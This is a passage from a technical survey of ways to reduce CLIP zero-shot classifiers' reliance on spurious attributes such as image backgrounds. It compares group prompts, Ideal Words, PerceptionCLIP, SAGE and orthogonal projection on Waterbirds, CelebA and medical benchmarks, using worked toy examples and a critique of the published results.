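# Removing spurious correlations from zero-shot CLIP classifiers: methods with and without auxiliary labels

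## How CLIP classifies images without training, and how a background misleads it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. To sort images into classes, a user writes one short description per class, and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose description scores highest. This is called zero-shot classification because the user collects no labelled examples and trains nothing.

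The scores often depend on things unrelated to the class. For example, CLIP often mistakes a seabird in front of trees for a land bird, presumably because land birds and trees appear together in web images and captions. A feature that accompanies a class in some data but doesn't define it is called a spurious attribute. Researchers have proposed several ways to make CLIP depend less on spurious attributes without retraining it. Some need only a few extra words from the user, while others need an annotator to record the background of every image. It is not obvious how much the annotations help, or when it is fair to compare a method that uses them with one that doesn't.

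### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and sentences into vectors, called embeddings, with the same number of dimensions. The image encoder comes in several versions, called backbones. The ones that recur in this field are two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, and a convolutional network, ResNet-50. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the inner product of an image embedding and a text embedding equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

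Training ran on batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ matches between an image and a text, and only $N$ of them are right. Training raises the inner products of the right matches and lowers those of the other $N^2-N$. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ for the embedding of its text, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle u_i,v_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle u_i,v_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle u_i,v_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle u_k,v_i\rangle/\tau}}\right].$$

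The first term treats each image as a multiple-choice question, with all the texts in the batch as possible answers. The second term does the same for each text, with the images as answers. The temperature $\tau$, which is also learned during training, controls how much small differences between inner products matter.

This loss does not distinguish a bird from the lake behind it. If photographs with "duck" in the caption usually show water, then water in a picture is good evidence about which caption belongs to it, so an image encoder that registers the water will reach a lower loss than one that ignores it. The text encoder also lowers the loss by placing "duck" close to pictures of water. Relying on water is not an error on the training data, but it becomes one when somebody uses the embeddings to classify the bird alone.

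### The prompts are a linear classifier

For a new task the user writes one text prompt per class, commonly "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Let $h$ be the embedding of the image and $w_k$ the embedding of the prompt for class $k$. The zero-shot rule picks the class with the largest inner product:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\,\langle h,w_k\rangle .$$

Radford and colleagues also divide the scores by the temperature and convert them into probabilities, which doesn't change which class ranks first. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

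Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* that the rule has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary image classifier. An ordinary classifier learns the weight vectors $w_k$ from labelled images, whereas CLIP's text encoder produces each one from a sentence. With two classes, the rule assigns the image to class 1 if $\langle h,\,w_1-w_2\rangle$ is positive and to class 2 if it is negative. The boundary between the classes is a flat surface perpendicular to $w_1-w_2$, and any image feature that lies along that direction affects the result. The user doesn't control which features these are, so if the embedding of "a photo of a waterbird" partly encodes water, the classifier also gives weight to the background.

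A classifier can also perform badly even when its embeddings are good. On most of the datasets Radford and colleagues tested, a linear classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings beat the prompts by 10 to 25 percentage points. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* greatly improved CLIP's accuracy on its weakest kinds of image by retraining only the final layer. So CLIP's image encoder extracts much of the information needed to tell the birds apart, but the prompts don't use it well. It may therefore be possible to fix the fault without changing the encoders.

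### A toy example

Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates. The first stands for the type of bird, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. The second stands for the background, positive for water and negative for land. Let the waterbird prompt have the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the landbird prompt (−0.6, −0.8). Both have length 1, and both lean more on the background than on the bird. Four kinds of image are possible:

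| Image | Embedding | Score for "waterbird" | Score for "landbird" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (0.6, 0.8) | +1.00 | −1.00 | waterbird, right |
| Waterbird on land | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | +0.28 | landbird, wrong |
| Landbird on land | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.00 | +1.00 | landbird, right |
| Landbird on water | (−0.6, 0.8) | +0.28 | −0.28 | waterbird, wrong |

For the waterbird on land, the bird contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = +0.36 to the waterbird score and the background contributes −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64, for a total of −0.28. The bird's contribution has the right sign, but the background outweighs it.

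The harmful term is a product of two numbers, one from the image and one from the prompt. In this example, editing either the image or the text to set its number to zero removes the term, which raises the score to +0.36 and corrects the answer. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and none is labeled "background", so a method must first find the direction to edit. Lu and colleagues' theoretical analysis uses essentially the same model, with random noise around each coordinate.

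### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the gap

The terms for measuring such failures come from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* divides the images into groups, one for each combination of a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. The gap is the average accuracy minus the worst-group accuracy.

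The toy classifier gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Its average accuracy depends on the mix of images. The average is 50% if each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, but 95% if 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. A high average can therefore hide complete failure on the unusual images, which worst-group accuracy reveals. Average accuracy also needs a stated mix. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues compute each group's accuracy on a balanced test set, then weight the groups by their shares in the skewed training set. For the same predictions, a plain average over the test images would give a different average accuracy, and so a different gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

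### Five benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for this purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land. The test images split each type evenly between land and water, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, according to both *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *SAGE* (2026).

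CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is the person's sex. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94% of the blond people are women. The test set keeps the natural imbalance because its images are real photographs, so more blond men can't be added by compositing. It contains 9,767 non-blond women, 7,535 non-blond men, 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men.

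ISIC consists of photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, list several spurious features in these photographs, including hair, rulers, ink markings, gel bubbles and coloured patches. Lu and colleagues consider only the patches. Patches appear with benign lesions, so a classifier that relies on them could classify a cancer as benign. There are three groups instead of four, because no group combines a malignant lesion with a patch. Other researchers split the dataset differently, so group counts from one paper do not apply to another. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), for instance, uses a validation set with groups of equal size. Three of the worst-group scores that Lu and colleagues publish, 65.87%, 61.11% and 21.43%, correspond to 83, 77 and 27 correct answers out of 126, which suggests that one test group holds 126 images.

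In the COVID-19 benchmark, classifiers detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The patient's sex is the spurious attribute, and combining it with pneumonia status gives four groups. Published worst-group scores suggest that these groups are very small. Plain zero-shot classification scores 44.83%, which equals 13 out of 29, and another published score, 52.17%, equals 12 out of 23. The later results of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues fit the same sizes, with 15 out of 23 and 21 out of 29. These sizes are inferred, and a few other published scores fit neither. If they are right, a single X-ray changes the worst-group accuracy by three to four points and the standard error of a score near 50% is about ten points, so small differences between methods on this benchmark mean very little.

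FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, such as airports and zoos. Its groups are five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania), regardless of class. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) list the region as the spurious feature in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, whereas Wu and colleagues list the spurious features as unknown. The second description seems more accurate, because a low score in one region may come from a misleading landscape, from buildings that look different there, or from poorer images.

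The usual version of FMoW comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data unlike their training data. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), FMoW's test set for later years has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018, an average of about 4,400 per region, and trained models generally do worst on Africa. The regions differ in size, and Oceania has the fewest training images. *Suitability Filter* (2025) divides the data into folds of at least 666 images for statistical tests.

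| Benchmark | Classes | Spurious attribute | Images per test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, waterbird | land or water background | landbirds 2,255 on land and 2,255 on water; waterbirds 642 and 642 |
| CelebA | blond, not blond | sex | not blond: 9,767 women, 7,535 men; blond: 2,480 women, 180 men |
| ISIC | benign, malignant | coloured patch | three groups, one of them probably 126 |
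| COVID-19 | pneumonia, no pneumonia | sex | four groups, two of them probably 23 and 29 |
| FMoW | 62 land uses | region | five regions, 22,108 images together in the 2016–2018 test set |

### Where zero-shot CLIP starts

Lu and colleagues measured plain zero-shot classification on all five benchmarks, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use the same starting scores on the four they test. Starting scores can differ in other papers because they depend on the wording of the prompts and the pretrained weights. For the medical images, Lu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a model related to CLIP and trained on scientific figures and their captions. A general-purpose CLIP backbone had a worst-group accuracy of 0% on these images.

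| Benchmark | Backbone | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 83.72% | 31.93% | 51.79 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 68.48% | 41.37% | 27.11 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 80.64% | 35.36% | 45.28 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 81.20% | 73.35% | 7.85 |
| ISIC | BiomedCLIP | 70.21% | 42.21% | 28.00 |
| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 61.81% | 44.83% | 16.98 |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 26.02% | 18.06% | 7.96 |

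CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 31.93%, is below the 50% expected from random guessing, and it comes from the larger of the two vision transformers. If the 83.72% average weights every test image equally, the worst group must consist of waterbirds. Each landbird group makes up 39% of the test set, so if either had an accuracy of 31.93%, the average could not exceed 73.5%. In that case, the worst group is presumably waterbirds on land, and CLIP classified 205 of its 642 images correctly.

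These two percentages are not enough to establish that the background causes the errors. A classifier that answered "landbird" too often, regardless of background, would also do badly on waterbirds on land. It would do just as badly on waterbirds on water, but it could still reach the published average because waterbirds are only 22% of the test images. Distinguishing the two explanations requires examining the embeddings or comparing accuracy on the same class across backgrounds.

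You et al. projected the embeddings of the Waterbirds images into two dimensions, and the points separated by background rather than by type of bird, though such projections can distort distances. Heat maps of the ResNet-50 backbone showed its last layer responding to a small part of the picture, often a part without the bird, but a handful of heat maps illustrates the problem more than it measures it.

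Using ViT-L/14, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured the distance from the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" to each group of image embeddings, relative to the group's spread. Landbirds on water were closer to the prompt than waterbirds on land. A general preference for the answer "landbird" would not produce that order, so the background seems to be at fault here, much as in the toy example.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) compares accuracy on each class with and without a given object, subtracting the accuracy on images without the object from the accuracy on images with it. In ImageNet, for example, CLIP with the ResNet-50 backbone recognises pacifiers less reliably when no baby is in the picture. A person must still judge whether a positive difference is a spurious correlation, because some objects or features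 belong to the class, such as the yellow paint on a taxi.

The same researchers report that CLIP did not learn the link between sex and hair colour in CelebA. The small gap in the table is consistent with this, and so are the group sizes. The standard test set has 180 blond men, and a score of 73.35% is impossible on 180 images because 132 correct answers give 73.33% and 133 give 73.89%. If Lu and colleagues used that test set, blond men were not the worst group for ViT-L/14. By contrast, the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA averaged 94.8% but scored only 41.1% on its worst group, which equals 74 of 180. That network had learned the correlation from its training images. CLIP was not trained on CelebA, so it can only have learned correlations from web data, and these need not be the ones the benchmark was designed to test. A correction method therefore has less to correct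 on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

### What else a method may receive

Plain zero-shot classification uses only the pretrained model, the class names and the image to be classified. Anything else is auxiliary information, and some kinds take much more effort to obtain than others. Class labels are an annotator's record of the true class of individual images, such as "waterbird". Spurious labels record the true value of the spurious attribute, such as "land background", and it matters whether a method needs them for a few example images or for the image it is classifying. An attribute list names the suspected attributes once for the whole task; for Waterbirds, "water background" and "land background" are enough. With this list, CLIP can guess each image's background by the zero-shot rule, and the guess, called a pseudo-label, can replace an annotation, though some guesses will be wrong. Unlabelled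 images from the task show which images are typical and need no annotation, but somebody must have collected them. A language model can propose the attribute list or write descriptions, so the user doesn't need to know the domain, but this introduces the language model's mistakes. Another pretrained network, such as the object detector that Yang and colleagues use to search for suspicious objects, requires no work from the user but still depends on the supervision used to train it.

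## Changing the text prompts

Image and prompt embeddings can both encode the background, but prompt embeddings are easier to change because a task has only a few prompts and the user writes them anyway. Four methods change only the prompt embeddings. Three need an attribute list, and the fourth needs only a set of general-purpose templates.

### Group prompts

The most obvious idea is to tell CLIP about the background. Instead of one prompt per class, the user writes one per group, such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background". Waterbirds then has four prompts, and FMoW, with 62 classes and five regions, has 310. CLIP compares the image with all of them and answers with the class named in the best match. With $w_{y,a}$ for the embedding of the prompt that names class $y$ and attribute value $a$, the rule is

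$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\,\max_a\,\langle h,w_{y,a}\rangle .$$

Group prompts, which name both the class and the spurious attribute, have mixed effects on worst-group accuracy. They should help with an image of a waterbird on land, because one prompt describes it exactly, whereas a plain waterbird prompt suggests water and a plain landbird prompt suggests land. But when Lu and colleagues tried them on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy fell from 31.93% to 10.44%, and average accuracy from 83.72% to 56.12%. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023) reports almost the same fall in worst-group accuracy on the same backbone, from 27.3% to 10.4%. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), group prompts raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9% with ViT-L/14, but lowered it on Waterbirds from 54.2% to 46.4% with ResNet-50.

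The 10.44% score must come from a waterbird group, because it equals 67 correct answers out of 642, the size of each waterbird group, and no number of correct answers in a landbird group gives it. If the averages weight all test images equally, accuracy on landbirds also fell, from at least 88% to at most 70%. A classifier that ignored the bird and sorted the photographs by background would average 50% on this test set and score 0% on its worst group. Group prompts came fairly close to those results, which suggests that CLIP may have been relying on the background.

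A likely reason is that the rule can compare classes using prompts with different backgrounds. For an image of a waterbird on land, "landbird with a land background" matches only the background, while "waterbird with a water background" matches only the bird. If the background counts for more, the landbird prompt scores higher, and only "waterbird with a land background" can beat it. This requires the text encoder to track which word describes the bird and which the background. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023) suspect in *PerceptionCLIP* that CLIP reads text more like an unordered bag of words. Such an encoder would hardly distinguish "waterbird with a land background" from "landbird with a water background", since both contain "water", "land" and "bird".

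In the toy example, suppose that naming the matching background doubles a prompt's background coordinate, and that the two mixed prompts share one embedding that is 0 on both coordinates. The prompt for a landbird on land becomes (−0.6, −1.6), or about (−0.35, −0.94) after scaling to length 1. The waterbird on land then scores +0.54 for "landbird with a land background" and 0 for the mixed prompts. The classifier still picks the wrong answer, by about the same margin as with the plain prompts (0.54 against 0.56), even though one of the four prompts describes the image exactly.

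No experiment has tested this explanation, and it can't account for every result. On ISIC, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.21% to 12.13%, although "benign" and "color patch" share no words. More generally, because the rule takes a maximum, it can assign most images to a single prompt whose embedding happens to lie close to them.

### Ideal Words: averaging over backgrounds

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, start from the same group prompts but average them instead of letting them compete. The new embedding for class $y$ is

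$$\bar w_y=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}w_{y,a},$$

where $A$ is the attribute list. They call the resulting vectors ideal words, because no actual word or phrase has that embedding. The method needs the class names and the attribute list, and it looks at no images. It runs once per task, after which classification costs the same as before.

In the toy example, let the prompt "waterbird on water" have the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and "waterbird on land" (0.6, −0.8). Their average is (0.6, 0). The landbird prompts average to (−0.6, 0). The image of a waterbird on land, at (0.6, −0.8), now scores +0.36 for waterbird and −0.36 for landbird, so CLIP classifies it correctly.

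The assumption behind this is that meanings add up. Trager and colleagues call a set of embeddings decomposable if each is a sum of one part per factor:

$$w_{y,a}=u_0+u_y+u_a .$$

Here $u_0$ is common to all the prompts, $u_y$ depends only on the class and $u_a$ only on the background. Averaging over backgrounds leaves $u_0+u_y$ plus the mean of the $u_a$, which is the same for every class and so doesn't affect their ranking. They also show that, if the image embeddings span the whole space, the prompt embeddings decompose this way if and only if CLIP's probabilities for class and background are independent given the image. Real embeddings don't decompose exactly, but simple averages give the closest decomposable set in squared distance.

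If the sum held exactly, group prompts would work as well as Ideal Words, because the best background would add the same amount to every class's score, and taking the maximum over backgrounds would give the same answer as taking the average. Trager and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the preferred class doesn't depend on the background named in the prompt and the preferred background doesn't depend on the class. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, Lu and colleagues measured 64.17% for Ideal Words and 10.44% for group prompts. Differences in wording between the two sets of prompts may explain some of this gap, but its size suggests that for many photographs the preferred class does change with the background in the prompt.

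Additivity alone also doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the word "waterbird" added +0.8 of water to every prompt, regardless of background. The embeddings would still be additive, but their average over backgrounds would be (0.6, 0.8), the same as the biased plain prompt. The toy calculation works because "on land" replaces the water that "waterbird" implies. Whether CLIP's text encoder does this has to be tested, and it may do so for some words and not for others.

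Trager and colleagues measured how close CLIP's embeddings are to additive on two collections of adjective–noun labels. In MIT-States, which combines 115 adjectives with 245 objects, the average squared distance was 0.23 between an embedding and its additive approximation, against 0.78 between two of the original embeddings. For UT Zappos, a collection of shoes, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58. The approximation captures much of each embedding but leaves a substantial error, and it was worse for phrases with a meaning of their own, such as "black friday".

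On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, averaging a few vectors raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 64.6% and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.0%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 83.9%, leaving a gap of 1.6 points between worst-group and average accuracy. The more elaborate method of projecting the spurious direction out of the text embeddings reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.1% on CelebA.

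### PerceptionCLIP: guess the context, then the class

An and colleagues let CLIP look at the image before deciding which background to put in the prompt. Their method, PerceptionCLIP, takes class names and a list of contexts, which may cover several attributes at once. Let $s(y,z;x)$ be the score of image $x$ against the prompt for class $y$ in context $z$. If a context has several descriptions, the method averages their embeddings and rescales the result to length 1. It then estimates how probable each context is:

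$$\hat p(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_y e^{s(y,z;x)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'}\sum_y e^{s(y,z';x)/\tau}} .$$

A variant replaces the class name with a neutral word such as "object". The second step computes the class probabilities within each context and weights them by that estimate:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_z \hat p(z\mid x)\,\frac{e^{s(y,z;x)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y',z;x)}} .$$

Every class in the fraction has the same background in its prompt. "Waterbird on land" is compared with "landbird on land", so matching the background favors neither class. The temperature $\tau$ is a setting of this method, separate from the temperature that CLIP learned in training. A larger $\tau$ weights the contexts more equally.

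At $\tau=1$ the normalising terms cancel, and the two steps reduce to the single rule $\arg\max_y\sum_z e^{s(y,z;x)}$. If all the scores are multiplied by a large constant before exponentiating, the largest term dominates the sum and the rule turns into group prompts. With a very small constant, the exponential is nearly linear, so the rule adds up the scores and gives the same answers as Ideal Words. PerceptionCLIP at $\tau=1$ therefore falls between group prompts, which can fail badly, and Ideal Words, which often works. Raising $\tau$ moves it away from group prompts. An and colleagues found that values of 3 or 5 usually worked best, which they take as a sign that CLIP's estimates of context are imperfect.

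To measure those guesses, they altered half of the ImageNet test images, for example by turning them upside down or adding noise, and used CLIP to identify the altered ones. CLIP was correct about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Naming the correct alteration in the prompt raised classification accuracy by an average of 1.16 percentage points, and naming the one CLIP had guessed raised it by 1.17. But strings of random characters raised it by 0.64, so roughly half the benefit did not depend on the meaning of the words. On Waterbirds, they used heat maps to estimate how much of the evidence came from the bird. With ViT-B/32, the share was 62.8% with no background in the prompt and 62.6% with the wrong one, and it rose slightly to 66.3% with the right one.

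The researchers wrote the context lists for Waterbirds and CelebA by hand, using what they knew of the datasets. The short Waterbirds list is "on land" and "on water", and a longer one adds nine more contexts, including "in forest", "on beach" and "with human". For CelebA they listed sex, age and race. They also tried a semi-automatic method on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. They retrieved similar images from LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned pictures, sampled about 200 captions and asked GPT-4 to extract up to five attributes with a few values each. The resulting list raised accuracy from 51.44% to 59.20%, about as much as a handmade list did, though some of GPT-4's attributes were clearly unsuitable, such as "hurricane" and "fortress".

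On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the short list barely changed worst-group accuracy, from 44.64% to 44.94%, while the long list raised it to 61.12%. With ViT-B/32, the short list raised it from 47.28% to 66.07%, more than the long list, which reached 60.33%. With ViT-B/16, the short list lowered it from 26.79% to 16.07%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. First, An and colleagues tested on the training images of Waterbirds and CelebA, and the Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. ResNet-50's improvement from 16.07% to 35.71% is therefore a change from 9 correctly classified birds to 20. Second, they tried temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the best result for each dataset, which requires labels that a user with a new task wouldn't have. They say that $\tau=1$ gives relatively good results when nothing better is known.

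Lu and colleagues ran all three methods under one set-up, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

| Benchmark | Backbone | Plain prompts | Group prompts | Ideal Words | PerceptionCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.93% | 10.44% | 64.17% | 54.12% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.37% | 43.46% | 60.28% | 59.78% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.36% | 49.84% | 39.09% | 48.21% |
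| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.35% | 68.94% | 76.67% | 78.70% |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.89% | 74.90% | 78.12% | 76.46% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 69.69% | 70.59% | 65.65% | 80.22% |
| ISIC | BiomedCLIP | 42.21% | 12.13% | 41.42% | 41.55% |
| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 44.83% | 27.58% | 23.53% | 48.84% |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 18.06% | 8.75% | 11.14% | 12.61% |

Ideal Words and PerceptionCLIP help on Waterbirds with every CLIP backbone. In the six other rows, Ideal Words lowers worst-group accuracy in five and PerceptionCLIP in three. On FMoW, all three methods do worse than plain prompts, perhaps because adding "over Africa" gives CLIP little information about what an airport there looks like from above. Results also vary with the model. On Waterbirds with ALIGN, a Google model of the same type as CLIP, plain prompts scored 47.50%, Ideal Words 51.71%, PerceptionCLIP 31.60% and group prompts 5.81%.

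### SAGE: choosing a template for each image

The methods above all require somebody to name the suspected attribute. *SAGE* (Spuriousness-Aware Guided Exploration), by Ye, Wang and colleagues, needs only the class names from the user. It uses a fixed set of 80 general templates, such as "a bright photo of a …" and "a sketch of the …", and chooses among them separately for each image.

For image $n$ with embedding $h_n$ and template $j$, let $w_i^j$ be the embedding of class $i$ in that template. The separation score is the difference between the highest and the lowest class score:

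$$\sigma_j^n=\max_i\,\cos(h_n,w_i^j)-\min_i\,\cos(h_n,w_i^j).$$

SAGE ranks the 80 templates by this score, keeps the top $K$, and averages each class's scores over them. It then picks the class with the highest average. By default $K=1$, so SAGE uses only the template with the widest margin.

Ye and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and two datasets whose groups are image sources. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. VLCS contains images of five classes from four photo collections. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 and the mean over five models (three CLIP backbones, ALIGN and the CLIP variant AltCLIP).

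| Dataset | ViT-L/14, plain | ViT-L/14, SAGE | Five models, plain | Five models, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.6% | 47.8% | 36.7% | 44.9% |
| CelebA | 74.0% | 83.9% | 75.3% | 80.6% |
| PACS | 79.8% | 84.6% | 75.5% | 81.9% |
| VLCS | 4.1% | 23.9% | 23.0% | 33.8% |

Across the five models, average accuracy rose on three datasets and fell from 76.1% to 75.8% on VLCS. Part of the Waterbirds gain comes from the templates rather than from how SAGE chooses among them, since a template picked at random from the 80 scored 40.1%, which accounts for 3.4 of the 8.2 points. On CelebA, a random template was no better than the plain prompt, so the gain there comes from SAGE's selection.

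Why should a wide margin indicate freedom from spurious cues? Ye and colleagues offer a theorem for two classes. Take an image $v$ of class 2 and a spurious feature $u_s$, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the text embeddings of the classes. Suppose that the feature nearly always accompanies both the image and the text for class 1, so that $p(u_s\mid v)\approx1$ and $p(u_s\mid u_1)\approx1$. Then

$$\frac{p(u_1\mid v)}{p(u_2\mid v)}\approx\frac{p(u_s\mid u_1)\,p(u_1)}{p(u_2\mid v)}>1,$$

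and the model leans towards the wrong class. The inequality depends on taking $p(u_2\mid v)$, the probability of the true class, to be close to zero. That comes very near to assuming the conclusion. The theorem also doesn't mention templates or margins. The link to SAGE is a separate, informal argument: a biased template brings the two class probabilities close together, whereas an unbiased one lets the true class stand out.

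This argument conflicts with the proof. If the true class has a probability near zero and the other class doesn't, the margin can be wide and the answer is wrong. In the toy example, the waterbird on land is at (0.6, −0.8). A template that encodes only the bird, with class embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), gives scores of +0.6 and −0.6, a margin of 1.2 and the right answer. A template that encodes only the background, with (0, 1) and (0, −1), gives −0.8 and +0.8, a margin of 1.6 and the wrong answer. SAGE would choose the second template because its margin is wider. With two classes, the separation score is the absolute value of $\langle h,w_1-w_2\rangle$, which can't distinguish a margin produced by the bird from one produced by the background.

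The published ablations don't show whether this happens often. A direct test would compare the margins of right and wrong answers within each group, but Ye and colleagues don't report one. They show that templates with higher separation scores tend to have higher worst-group accuracy on all five models, but only for CelebA. CelebA is the easier case because CLIP doesn't seem to have learned the link between sex and hair colour, so a spurious cue is less likely to produce a wide margin.

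On Waterbirds, where the cue is strong, the evidence is mixed. With ResNet-50, SAGE scored 41.3%, below a random template (45.8%) and the average of all 80 (48.4%), as one would expect if wide margins sometimes came from the background. With ViT-B/32, SAGE scored 46.0%, above a random template (34.2%) and the average of all 80 (23.5%), and it also did best with the other three models. The objection therefore still rests mostly on reasoning, since only one of the five models supports it.

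SAGE's choice of template also varies less across images than its design suggests. Ye and colleagues found that one template dominated in each dataset. For Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, it was "a bright photo of a …". A template whose two class embeddings lie far apart will tend to produce wide margins whatever the image shows. So SAGE may work largely by finding one good template per dataset. In that case, users could get most of the benefit by fixing that template in advance, if there were a way to recognise it without labels.

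## Projecting the spurious direction out of the text embeddings

Averaging over backgrounds leaves a prompt biased if the word "waterbird" itself adds water to the embedding, whatever else the prompt mentions. Orthogonal projection can handle that case by finding the directions in the embedding space that represent the background and removing each class prompt's component along them. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) applied it to CLIP in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, borrowing the idea from earlier work on gender bias in word embeddings. The method uses the class names and a list of attributes, but no images.

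### Deleting a direction

Chuang and colleagues first checked whether each class prompt was closer to one background than the other. The landbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with prompts about land and 0.66 with prompts about water. For the waterbird prompt, the figures were 0.65 and 0.70. All four are high because text embeddings are similar to each other whatever they describe. *ReCLIP* (2023) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between text embeddings, against 0.23 between an image and the text for its own class. Only the differences between the prompts are informative, and each bird prompt was closer to its expected background. On CelebA, the blond-hair prompt was closer to "female" (0.85) than to "male" (0.77), so the text encoder links hair colour with sex, even though CLIP shows little sign of using that link when classifying the photographs.

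To remove the lean, the user writes several prompts that name only the spurious attribute. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues wrote four about land (a land background, a forest, a mountain and a wood) and four about water (a water background, an ocean, a beach and a port). The embeddings of these prompts form the columns of a matrix $A$, which gives the projection matrix

$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top .$$

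The user multiplies each class prompt $w_k$ by $P_0$ and then classifies as usual. Chuang and colleagues call this Orth-Proj. The multiplication subtracts $A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top w_k$, the weighted sum of the spurious prompts closest to $w_k$. The remainder is orthogonal to every spurious prompt, because $A^\top P_0w_k=A^\top w_k-A^\top w_k=0$.

In the toy example, let $A$ have a single column, the embedding (0, 1) of "water background". Then $P_0$ keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, so the class prompts (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) become (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0). Ideal Words gave the same two prompts, so CLIP again classifies the waterbird on land correctly. A second column for "land background" at (0, −1) lies on the same line, so the projection would remove the same direction. The user would have to leave this column out, because the inverse in the formula exists only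 if no column is a linear combination of the others.

Projection also removes the attribute from prompts that name it on purpose, which matters for image search but not for classifying birds. *SANER* (2024) gives the example of "a photo of a female doctor", whose embedding loses the information that the doctor is female.

### Why a few prompts estimate the directions badly

Real backgrounds such as forests, beaches, ports and lakes differ along more than one direction in the embedding space. Eight prompts can remove at most eight directions out of hundreds, and any trace of the background in the other directions stays in the class prompt embeddings.

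The embeddings of the spurious prompts can also contain information about the class. Suppose that the embedding of "water background" includes a small waterbird component, so that it is (0.28, 0.96) instead of (0, 1). Projection then changes the waterbird prompt's embedding to about (0.34, −0.10), which removes nearly half of its bird component and leaves its background component pointing slightly towards land.

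### Calibrating the projection

Chuang and colleagues' remedy, Orth-Cali, uses pairs of prompts that describe the same class with different spurious attributes, such as "a landbird with land background" and "a landbird with water background". A good projection should give both prompts in a pair the same embedding. For Waterbirds, they paired up five sentences about each type of bird, and for CelebA they needed only two pairs, one for each hair colour. Ideal Words averages the same kind of group prompts.

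Let $n$ be the number of pairs and $d_m$ the difference between the two embeddings in pair $m$. Orth-Cali looks for a matrix $P$ that stays close to $P_0$ while bringing the members of each pair together:

$$\min_P\;\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\|Pd_m\|^2+\|P-P_0\|^2 .$$

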